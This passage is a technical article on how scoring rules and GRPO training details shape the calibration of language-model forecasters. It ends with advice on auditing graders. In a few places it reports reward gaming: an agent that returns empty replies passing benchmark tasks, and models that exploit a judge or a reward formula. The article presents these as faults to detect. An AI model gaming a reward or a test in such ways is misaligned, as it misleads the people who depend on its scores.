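| Beta(2,8) | Around 20% | 9.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | Around 50% | Almost 0 |

In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers call sharply peaked scores "practically non-strict". Under Beta(30,90), for example, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets almost the same score as one who always says 85 per cent.

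They also found that the choice of score can change who looks like a good forecaster. When they ranked ten people on the same 21 questions about world events, the Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. The person in third place under the Brier score came last under the log score because of a few extreme, wrong forecasts. With so few people and questions, a few errors can greatly change the rankings.

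### Five scores on one model

The most direct comparison of proper scores for training is *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). Turtel, Tetlock and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with each of the five scores in the table above, keeping the questions, the number of training steps and all other settings the same. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and asked about events 7 to 90 days ahead.

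Each model answered every test question five times. Always answering 28.5 per cent, the share of test events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. The last column gives the average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Score used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
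| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five trained models beat the untrained one by more than chance would explain. The best four were within about 0.003 of each other, while training improved the score by about 0.02. The order of those four changed when the researchers counted only one answer per question, with the model trained on Beta(2,8) coming first and the one trained on the Brier score third.

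The model trained on Beta(8,8) clearly did worst, and its calibration error hardly improved. This may be because the score has almost no penalty for errors at low probabilities, while most of the events did not happen and many deserved a low probability. But the model also did worse than the other four on the Beta(8,8) score itself, so a developer who cares most about forecasts near 50 per cent can't assume that training on a score concentrated there will produce the best ones.

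The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate where the improvements came from. It divides forecast errors into three parts:

- Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Information is the extent to which the forecasts vary with what actually happens. More of it is better.
- Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as answering 20 per cent one time and 40 the next.

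The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Score used as reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

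The log and Brier rows add up to almost the same total, but the Brier-trained model gained more information and the log-trained model became more consistent. The difference matters in practice because a developer can reduce noise by combining several of a model's answers, but this adds no information that the model lacks. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026.

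Most of these results come from a single training run per score. For log and Brier, the team trained three models each, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance element in training. The log-trained models now had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Brier scores varied by up to 0.005 among models trained with the same score, so the seed mattered more than the choice between log and Brier. Average calibration error was lower with the log score (0.043 compared with 0.066), although the worst of the three log runs, at 0.063, fell within the Brier runs' range of 0.059 to 0.073. The difference between more information and less noise appeared again in these repeated runs.

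Every training run had the same number of steps, but the longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest, so some runs used far more computing than others. The team also used the same settings for every score rather than tuning them for each. The comparison covers only one model and one set of questions, and 27 per cent of the training questions resolved Yes. A score like Beta(2,8) might do worse where most events happen.

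### Errors in the cheaper direction

Some scores penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what a model learns. They trained three small models to answer mathematics and reading questions and to state their confidence. Under every reward, the best response was to state an honest confidence, but the rewards differed in whether they penalised overconfidence or underconfidence less.

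The trained models generally leaned towards the kind of error that their reward penalized less, so those trained with rewards more lenient towards overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. The exception was one model on difficult mathematics, where many answers had an invalid format.

If w(t) falls as t rises, an overstatement is penalised less than an equally large understatement, because it passes through thresholds with less weight. A forecaster that can't get every probability right therefore loses less by erring upwards. The Beta(2,8) weight falls above 12.5 per cent, but the model trained on that score had the largest estimated reduction in bias, so in that experiment the effect was either small or outweighed by other changes.

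### Stability and luck

Mantic's run, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026, trained the same GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. The test used Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 and the site's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, so the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65 to 69 per cent. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, the gain was 3 points instead of 7.

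The trained model was also useful in combination with other models, because its errors differed from theirs. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Mantic used the Brier score as the reward, even though the test used a log score, because it found that training was more stable. It suggests that this could be because the Brier score has a worst possible value and the log score doesn't. The post gives no figures for the comparison, but a calculation supports the explanation. Suppose a model answers 1 per cent on one attempt and 5 per cent on another, and compare that with a pair of answers at 50 and 54 per cent:

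| Answers compared | Outcome | Difference in Brier reward | Difference in log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | No | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1% and 5% | Yes | 0.078 | 1.61 |
| 50% and 54% | No | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| 50% and 54% | Yes | 0.038 | 0.08 |

When an unlikely event happens, a small change in a low forecast changes the log score about twenty times as much as the same change near 50 per cent. For the Brier score, the difference is only about twofold. A few surprises can therefore dominate a training step that uses the log score. Turtel's team still got good results when they trained the same model on the log score three times, after limiting how extreme the probabilities could be.

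Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training forecasters, also uses the Brier score. In its example, training improved Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score on later questions from 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153. Qwen had lost most of its gain after 96 of 128 steps, but it recovered by the next check.

No proper score removes the luck in a single outcome. If the true chance is 50 per cent, an answer of 54 per cent gets a better reward than an answer of 50 half the time. The average advantage of answering 50 becomes as large as its standard error only after about 620 such questions, with either the Brier or the log score.

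Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, ran into this problem with small models. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A model graded against the answer gave the right number about 75 per cent of the time. A model graded against a random Yes or No drawn with that probability was right about 65 per cent of the time after 512 examples, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for the correct format. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events came to answer 50 per cent to every question.

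Levy had more success using Polymarket prices as the target. After training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model trained this way scores best by giving the market's price, even when the market is wrong. Levy thinks his outcome-based results were weakened by a normalisation step that he would now leave out. The larger models described above did learn from outcomes, training on thousands of questions instead of hundreds.

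### Why ties teach nothing

If all the answers in a GRPO group receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. This is common when the reward has only a few possible values.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how often it happened while a model trained on school mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. In 800 groups of four answers, all four were wrong in 55 per cent of the groups and all four were right in 14 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the groups were wasted. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance of a tie in a group of G answers is

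p^G + (1 − p)^G

Larger groups of answers tie less often. With four answers per question, training raised accuracy only from 25.5 to 28.4 per cent on average, but with eight it reached 81.7 per cent. However, the model then has to generate twice as many answers.

Forecasts are especially prone to ties because one outcome settles every answer in the group. Suppose a score rewards only being on the correct side of 50 per cent, and each of eight answers has a 90 per cent chance of falling on the same side. All eight will then agree 43 per cent of the time, and they will tie whatever the outcome. On a scorecard with hits, partials and misses, a model whose claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being graded a partial will get eight partials in 66 per cent of groups. Once a model has become this vague, most of its groups do nothing to make it more precise.

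Two answers to the same question get the same Brier or log score only if they give the same probability. Thinking Machines reports that this makes ties very unlikely and let Mantic train with groups of only eight answers. But if a model answers 50 per cent every time, as Levy's did, its answers tie on every question, and training can't move it from 50 per cent under any score.

A scale with more grades can give worse results. *CoRPO* (2025) compared two scales for a judge rating answers during training, one with four grades and one from 0 to 10. The average result on familiar tasks was 0.56 with four grades and 0.37 with the finer scale. A judge's choice between a 6 and a 7 may be mostly noise, which GRPO would reinforce. A proper score avoids this source of noise because a formula determines the differences between scores, although chance in the outcome still adds noise.

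### Which score for which use

The Brier score is a sensible default for general forecasting. It is less sensitive than the log score to mistakes in the recorded outcomes. If a model gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance and the grader wrongly records a Yes, the Brier loss is four times what it would be for an answer of 50 per cent, and the log loss is ten times what it would be. When the model answers in words, the Brier score also has the advantage that it can be combined with a reward for accuracy without giving the model an incentive to make deliberate errors.

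The log score is better suited to rare events with serious consequences, provided that the outcome data are reliable. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent and the model reports 1 per cent, the Brier score penalises this tenfold error about one-twentieth as much as it penalises reporting 54 per cent when the true chance is 50. Under the log score, the tenfold error receives about twice the penalty of the 54 per cent forecast. The lower noise of the log-trained models may also matter to someone who acts on a single forecast rather than an average of several.

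With more than two possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose two forecasters each gave the winner of an election 50 per cent. The first gave the remaining 50 per cent to a single rival, and the second split it equally between two rivals. Their log scores are the same, but their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.375 respectively. The log score is more natural if users only care how much probability the forecast gave to the actual winner.

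Weighted scores are for users who know which decision the forecast will inform. Buja and colleagues recommend placing the weight near the probability at which the user would act, but expect this to help simple models more than flexible ones. Language models are very flexible, so they may benefit less, and the Beta(8,8) result is a reason not to concentrate the weight too narrowly. A developer could instead train on the Brier score and use the weighted score to choose between trained models. Adding a weighted score to the Brier score would also still penalize errors at every probability, but these experiments did not include such a mixture.

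## Keeping the training procedure from changing the incentive

The training procedure alters a score before using it to update the model. GRPO subtracts the group's average, and its standard version also divides by how widely the group's scores vary. Developers also add penalties for unusable answers, for drifting from the starting model or for bad writing. Each of these steps can change which probability earns the highest reward, even if the score is strictly proper. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a proper score degrades calibration in practice. The test case was forecasting the winner of an American football game in progress.

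### Dividing by the spread

Subtracting the group's average is harmless. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that for yes-or-no questions it only shrinks the expected update, by one eighth in a group of eight answers, and leaves its direction alone. Standard GRPO goes further:

adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it keeps the updates at a similar size from one question to the next, but it hides how much the answers differ in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, the two groups' rewards look nearly the same.

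With forecasts, the division also distorts the probabilities. All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so the algorithm divides by the spread of the Yes scores if the event happened and by the spread of the No scores if it didn't. The outcome with the smaller spread then counts for more. If the event has probability p, the report that training favours in a large group is

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

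where σ₁ is the spread of the scores after a Yes and σ₀ the spread after a No. (Developers add a tiny constant to each spread to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the true probability is 70 per cent and the spreads are 0.1 and 0.3. Then 0.7/0.1 is 7 and 0.3/0.3 is 1, so the favoured report is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

### Why forecasts run to the extremes

The spreads depend on the model's own answers. If the answers cluster around r, a small change in an answer changes the Brier score in proportion to 1 − r after a Yes and to r after a No. Around 75 per cent, the No scores therefore vary about three times as much as the Yes scores, as in the example above. Putting these spreads into the formula gives a simple rule for the odds, the chance of a Yes divided by the chance of a No:

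favoured odds = true odds × odds of the current answers

A true probability of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3. If the model's answers correctly cluster at 70 per cent, training pushes them towards about 84 per cent. Once they reach that, it pushes them towards 93 per cent, and then 97. If the true probability is below 50 per cent, the same process pushes the answers towards zero. The log score and other smooth proper scores for yes-or-no questions lead to the same rule, because the weight that distinguishes one score from another cancels out of the ratio.

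This calculation assumes a large group of similar answers. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they simulated groups of 1,000 answers scored with the log score. The bias was negligible when the answers were spread evenly over all probabilities, but it appeared when they gathered around the true value and grew as the answers became more extreme.

The problem takes another form in small groups. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division removes the size of the difference and leaves only its sign. If the answers are 70 and 90 per cent and 70 is correct, the higher answer's Brier score is better by 0.08 after a Yes and worse by 0.32 after a No. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences are 0.056 and 0.096, so the honest answer does better on average. After the division both differences have the same size, and the answer of 90 per cent does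 better on average because it has the better score seven times out of ten.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on invented data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a Yes, and trained a minimal model that could only pick a number from 0.01 to 0.99. Their second experiment used a language model, Qwen3-4B, and results from CRISPR gene-editing experiments. The model had to give the probability that turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. Both experiments used the log score as the reward.

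| Experiment | Version of GRPO | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | With division | 0.239 | 75% |
| Invented data | Without division | 0.002 | 75% |
| CRISPR | With division | 0.292 | 67% |
| CRISPR | Without division | 0.036 | 68% |

On the invented data, the model trained with standard GRPO gave a forecast of 0.99 for every category with a probability above 50 per cent and 0.01 for every category below it. It picked the likelier side about 75 per cent of the time while stating 99 per cent confidence, and the difference between those two figures is its calibration error. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50 per cent a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the overconfidence.

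Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread, were also well calibrated in both experiments. The CRISPR comparison shows somewhat more damage from standard GRPO than it would have with early stopping, because the researchers tested all the models near the end of training, long after standard GRPO's score on validation data had begun to fall.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same thing with real events and the Brier score. Of the forecasts from their model trained with standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent were below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version without the division. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the standard GRPO model wrote in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of exactly zero.

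In that experiment, removing the division made the model sometimes switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or write gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for this. Removing it also changes the size of the updates. A developer can safely correct this with a fixed multiplier, because it applies equally to every outcome. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used a multiplier of 6, and its model improved faster than with the division.

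### More than two outcomes

*AlphaBet*, by Ye and colleagues, extends the formula to questions with any number of outcomes. Its agent forecasts on several dates before each event. Training favours a report that divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The report matches the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal.

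With more outcomes the distortion need not be overconfidence. Here are the favoured reports for an election in which candidates A, B and C have true chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, with invented spreads:

| Spread of scores if A, B or C wins | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 29% | 53% | 18% |

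The favourite's lead is too large in the second row and disappears in the third, and B becomes the favourite in the fourth. Ye and colleagues prove that the forecast becomes sharper whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

That is what happened in their own runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. After 39 training steps, the results on 3,188 forecasts were:

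| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Each unusable forecast counts as a loss of 2, the worst possible, which explains about half of the gap in the first row. Without those forecasts, the losses in that row are roughly 0.71 and 0.67. Unusable forecasts hardly affect the second row. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training on the log score with the division apparently made the model worse.

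Ye and colleagues also compared the models only on forecasts that were usable in both versions. The division still made both scores significantly worse, mainly by worsening calibration, but did not significantly change how often the model named the right outcome. Their proof assumes that every answer in a group rests on the same evidence. In the experiment, each attempt did its own searching, so the measured results are a better guide to the size of the effect than the proof.

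### Penalties that stop counting

Dividing by the spread can also cancel a penalty for wrong answers. Take a group of eight in which seven answers are "I don't know", with a reward of 0, and one is an attempt. The division turns the attempt's reward into about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the original reward or penalty. With a penalty of 4.5 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 82 per cent sure, but in groups like this one, training favours answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure.

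*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that have almost stopped answering, so a group rarely contains more than one attempt. The same arithmetic applies to a scorecard with hits, partials and misses. In a group of one partial and seven misses, the partial gets an adjusted reward of 2.6 whether it is worth half a point or a tenth. A developer who cut the credit for partials to discourage vague claims would see no effect in such groups.

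### Answers without a usable probability

Sometimes a model runs out of space before giving a probability, leaves it out, or writes "quite likely" instead. The developer has to assign these responses some reward, and if it is too high, the model gains by not giving a probability.

An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p). If an unusable answer costs c, not answering pays whenever p(1 − p) is greater than c:

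| Loss for an unusable answer | Beliefs at which an honest forecaster should not answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | All except complete certainty |
| 0.1 | Between 11% and 89% |
| 0.2 | Between 28% and 72% |
| 0.25 | None (a tie at exactly 50%) |
| 1 | None |

A loss of 0.25 for nonsense answers deters them only if the model is already fairly well calibrated. If an event has probability p and the model reports q, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which exceeds 0.25 when q is further from p than p is from 50 per cent. For example, a model that says 85 per cent about events that happen 60 per cent of the time loses 0.30 on average, so it would score better by writing nonsense. Untrained models are often overconfident, so the problem is greatest early in training.

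Turtel and colleagues used a loss of 1 in training and a loss of 0.25 only in evaluation, which does not train the model. Their paper also expresses the smaller penalty as a training reward of −0.25, so a developer could easily copy the wrong one.

The reward for a malformed answer also has to suit the scoring scale. Thinking Machines gives malformed answers 0 in its public recipe, which is the worst score there because a perfect forecast earns 1. On a negative Brier scale, 0 is the best possible score. Turtel and colleagues assign −1 when they can't find a probability. They also write that a formatting error "zeroes the reward", which would be a serious mistake if it applied to their Brier reward, but the phrase probably refers to their separate marks for writing quality.

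*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five scores and sets the penalty for an unusable answer separately for each: 0 for the spherical score, −1 for the Brier and beta scores, and −8 for the log score. An unusable answer therefore never does better than the worst usable one. Questions with several outcomes need a larger Brier penalty because a forecaster who is certain of the wrong outcome scores −2, so Ye and colleagues use −2.

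The training procedure also penalizes badly formatted answers and calls to search tools that don't exist. These penalties don't change which forecast is best, because they can only lower the reward and an agent can avoid them completely without altering its probabilities. The best forecaster that also follows the format therefore still has the highest expected reward. This would no longer hold if the format check rejected some honest forecasts, such as probabilities below 1 per cent.

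### Clipped probabilities and floors

If a forecast assigns zero probability to what happened, its log score is minus infinity, which is unusable in training. Developers prevent this in two ways that look alike but affect the incentive differently.

One option is to clip the stated probability before scoring it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* raises probabilities below 0.1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and lowers those above 99.9 per cent to 99.9 per cent, so the worst possible log score is about −6.9. Honest reporting still earns the highest expected reward, but a model that believes the probability is 0.01 per cent gets the same reward for reporting any number from zero to 0.1 per cent. Clipping therefore weakens the main argument for the log score, which is its sensitivity to rare events. A developer who needs the model to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in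 a hundred thousand has to set the limits closer to zero and 100 per cent.

The other way is to put a floor only under the probability of the outcome that occurred. Ye and colleagues did this in their runs with the log score, and they prove that the resulting score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a 0.05 per cent chance and the floor is 0.1 per cent. If the event happens, a forecaster who reports zero and one who honestly reports 0.05 per cent both get the floor's score. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster who reported zero gets a perfect score and the honest one gets slightly less.

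Rounding down to zero improves the expected score for any probability below about 2.7 times the floor, so a floor of 1 per cent affects forecasts of events with a chance of up to 2.7 per cent. With a floor of 0.1 per cent, the gain per forecast is tiny and probably did little harm in these runs. For yes-or-no questions, clipping the stated probability at both ends removes the incentive. The Brier score needs neither a floor nor clipping because its penalty is already bounded.

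### Staying close to the starting model

Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's outputs become less like the starting model's. This is called a KL penalty because developers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It helps keep the model's writing readable, but it also penalizes changes to the model's forecast probabilities.

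With a penalty coefficient β, the best compromise multiplies the starting chance of each answer by e^(expected reward/β) and then rescales. Suppose the true probability is 70 per cent, and the starting model gives that answer only one time in ten and a higher one otherwise. If the KL penalty applies only to the choice between these two answers, the trained model should answer 70 per cent this often:

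| Coefficient β | If the usual answer was 90% | If the usual answer was 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 0.005 | 99.7% | 15% |
| 0.001 | Nearly always | 58% |

A small coefficient on the KL penalty lets training correct large errors but preserves much of the small ones, because the Brier score penalizes small errors so lightly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leaves the penalty out for this reason, and Ye and colleagues set it to zero. Turtel and colleagues used an initial coefficient of 0.005 but reset the comparison model to the current one at every round, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how far it could eventually move.

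A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the other problems either. Bereket and Leskovec used a coefficient of 0.001 in the CRISPR experiment, and the model trained with standard GRPO still became extremely overconfident. Che and colleagues show why the penalty may also fail to stop a model from abstaining on everything. If the starting model answers 88 per cent of questions, never answering has a divergence of about 2.1, so a coefficient of 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty's pull back towards answering also weakens as the model's chance of answering approaches zero.

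Che and colleagues' theory applies when one general tendency to abstain affects many questions at once. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that, under a heavy penalty for errors, their model abstained even on mathematics problems it had always solved. Che and colleagues' remedy, mentioned earlier, is to have the model always answer and report its confidence. Ordinary software then withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold.

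### Marks for reasoning and style

A developer may also want the model to explain its forecasts well. Turtel and colleagues took off points for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and could add points for good ones. With these measures, training on the larger question set produced less gibberish, and 13.1 per cent of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

The penalties for gibberish are fairly safe, because a model can write clearly whatever probability it reports. Marks for quality are riskier, since a judge may find a confident conclusion more convincing. Suppose 60 per cent of the reward comes from the Brier score and 40 per cent from a judge's mark between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the judge's mark rises steadily as forecasts move away from 50 per cent, and is 0.15 higher at 0 or 100 per cent. The forecast with the highest expected reward is then 10 percentage points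 too extreme, so a model whose estimate is 70 per cent does best by reporting 80 per cent.

Even an unbiased judge can have more influence than its weight suggests, because the influence of each part of the reward depends on how much it varies within a group. If two answers give 70 and 75 per cent and the truth is 70, the expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.0025, or 0.0015 after weighting. If the marks for their explanations differ by 0.05, the difference after weighting is 0.02, which is 13 times as large. GRPO would then mostly reinforce the better-written answer.

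One developer tried these weights in 2025 when fine-tuning o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, hoping that marks for reasoning would discourage it from memorising events. On 35 tournament questions, the trained model averaged 3.2 points and an untrained version averaged 4.2. This is weak evidence about the mixed reward, because the sample was small and the two systems also differed in how they did research and combined forecasts.

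One failure illustrates the risk. The question was whether the forecasters on a website would raise their estimate of a change in tax rules within about two weeks. The trained model gave a probability of 74 per cent because, according to many legal analyses, the change had already become law. The question resolved No. The argument was well sourced but largely irrelevant to the question, and a judge that marks reasoning without access to the outcome could easily reward it.

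It is safer to treat quality as a minimum standard. An answer passes if it is readable and gives an explanation. Answers that fail lose a fixed amount, and the rewards for those that pass differ only by their proper scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* gives no marks for reasoning.

### Keeping only the best answers

Some training methods use the score only to rank the answers to each question, then train the model to imitate the best one. This rewards exaggeration even if the score is proper.

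Suppose a model gives five answers, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, about an event with a 70 per cent chance, and is trained to imitate the one that scores best. The best-scoring answer is 90 per cent if the event happens and 50 per cent if it doesn't, so the model never imitates the honest answer of 70 per cent. Over many such questions, it imitates 90 per cent seven times out of ten and 50 per cent the rest of the time, for an average of 78 per cent.

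Ranking pairs of answers has the same bias as standard GRPO in groups of two. In another experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to the outcome, which made them more accurate on a separate test. Ranking can evidently teach a model to use evidence better, but it still favours the more extreme of two well-reasoned answers whenever both lie on the side of the more likely outcome.

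People face a similar incentive in forecasting competitions where only the highest total score wins. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) analyse this incentive for the quadratic score, equivalent to the Brier score, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. A weak forecaster can gain by exaggerating, because a wider range of possible totals gives a better chance of coming first. Many people had assumed this incentive disappears with enough questions.

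Monroe and colleagues prove that honest reporting doesn't always give a forecaster the best chance of winning. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance, and the others know nothing and say 50 per cent every time. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 10 and 90, she beats the others as long as fewer than 30 per cent of the events go against her. If she reports 30 and 70 instead, she wins as long as fewer than 40 per cent do. Hedging lowers her expected score, but it wins whenever honesty would, and in some other cases. This is true however many events there are.

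They also give conditions under which two forecasters will be approximately honest. Each must think the contest is fairly even, with a roughly 20 to 80 per cent chance of winning, and must be quite uncertain about the difference between their final scores. Adding questions increases that uncertainty, but it also makes the more skilled forecaster more likely to win, so the contest may stop being even. With more than two good forecasters, Monroe and colleagues expect them to exaggerate again, since each has to beat the best of the others.

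Choosing the best of a model's answers to one question is close to the worst case, because it involves several equally skilled competitors and a single event. A developer who wants to train by imitation can instead keep each answer with a probability equal to 1 minus its Brier loss. In the example with five answers, the model's honest answer is then kept 79 per cent of the time, and the answers of 50 and 90 per cent are each kept 75 per cent of the time. The honest answer's advantage is small, so training needs many more questions for it to have an effect.

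## Testing a grader and the model trained on it

A developer can find many of these faults before training, with a short program and some test answers. Other faults appear only while the model is learning, or when independent judges look at its answers, so the audit has to continue during and after training.

### Before training

The audit starts by computing the best report for every belief from 0 to 100 per cent, in one-point steps. The program should call the actual reward code, with its clipping, penalties and default values, because a mistake can be in the code as easily as in the formula. Under a strictly proper score, a plot of the best report against the belief is a diagonal line. A flat stretch means the best report is the same for several different beliefs, and a jump to 0 or 100 per cent means the score rewards exaggeration.

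This calculation relies on the developer's assumptions about how the grader treats each kind of answer. The developer tests those assumptions with dummy forecasters, each of which does no research and follows one fixed rule, such as always answering Yes. The developer runs the dummies' answers through the complete grader, including any judge.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports serious faults in published tests of AI agents. In one test, agents handle requests from airline customers. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes those tasks if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that only returned empty replies passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. In another test, the judge accepted an empty reply whenever the expected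 answer was "N/A".

These dummies suit a forecasting grader:

| Dummy | Likely fault if it scores well |
|---|---|
| Always answers Yes | The data contain too many events that resolved early |
| Always gives the base rate | The score ignores how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones |
| Always writes a vague claim | The judge is lenient, or partial credit is too high |
| Lists every possible answer | The judge only looks for the right name |
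| Makes only safe claims due next week | The grader ignores how easy a claim is |
| Makes only claims due in ten years | Unresolved claims earn credit |
| Returns nothing | The default reward is too high |

Some dummies also test the code, because their correct scores are known in advance. Always answering 50 per cent must give a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Probabilities drawn uniformly at random give an average score of one third, as *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out. That paper scores agents by how much they improve on the market's Brier score, so an agent that copies the market price must get exactly zero.

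Dummies are also a useful reference for real models. A dummy that gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771 (lower is better) on the questions Ye and colleagues used. A model trained with Chandak and colleagues' method scored 0.765, although it named the right outcome 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the dummy. The model's poor probabilities cancelled nearly all the benefit of naming the right outcome more often.

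The last test before training the forecasting model combines the reward with the training algorithm. The developer can run it on a toy model like Bereket and Leskovec's, which takes very little compute to train and learns from events with known probabilities. Because the developer knows the true probabilities, they can compare the model's forecasts with them directly instead of averaging over many outcomes. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, models trained with standard GRPO remained overconfident even when the number of updates per batch and the limits on each update were changed.

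One way to test a scorecard is to let the toy model choose between bold and vague wordings, and between near and distant deadlines. This test can't show how a judge will treat real prose, so the dummies also have to go through the full grader.

### During training

The reward usually rises during training whether or not the forecasts improve. The developer should therefore keep a fixed set of resolved questions out of training and ask each saved version of the model for probabilities on them. The developer should score these probabilities with a proper score other than the reward, such as the Brier score if the reward is a scorecard, or the log score if the reward is the Brier score.

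Ye and colleagues tested every saved version of their models this way. When they divided by the spread, both the Brier and log scores got progressively worse, whichever one they used as the reward.

A second score can also show that an improvement is narrow. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the model trained on Beta(8,8) improved its Brier score by 0.013 but its log score by only 0.005. In the same comparison, the model trained on the Brier score improved its log score by 0.040.

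The developer should also track the mix of verdicts, the length of answers, the share of non-answers and the time until the chosen claims resolve. Software can measure specificity roughly by counting the claims that contain a name, a number and a date. These measures give early warning of several faults:

| Change during training | Fault it suggests |
|---|---|
| More "partial" verdicts, flat Brier score | Partial credit rewards vague claims |
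| Rising reward, worsening proper score | The model is exploiting the judge or the reward formula |
| Steady accuracy, worsening Brier and log scores | The algorithm or reward favours exaggeration |
| Longer answers, no better when regraded | The judge gives points for covering more topics |
| More answers of "Unknown" or without a probability | Non-answers earn too much, or errors cost too much |
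| Deadlines moving closer | Safe short-term claims earn easy points |
| Deadlines moving further away | Claims earn credit before they resolve |
| Forecasts of Yes well above the base rate | Early results are over-represented |
| Nearly identical answers within each group | Ties leave the model little to learn from |

None of these signs proves a fault. For example, both the Beta(8,8) model and the more accurate Brier-trained model wrote longer answers after training. The developer should read a sample of answers from before and after the change, ideally on the same questions.

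### After training

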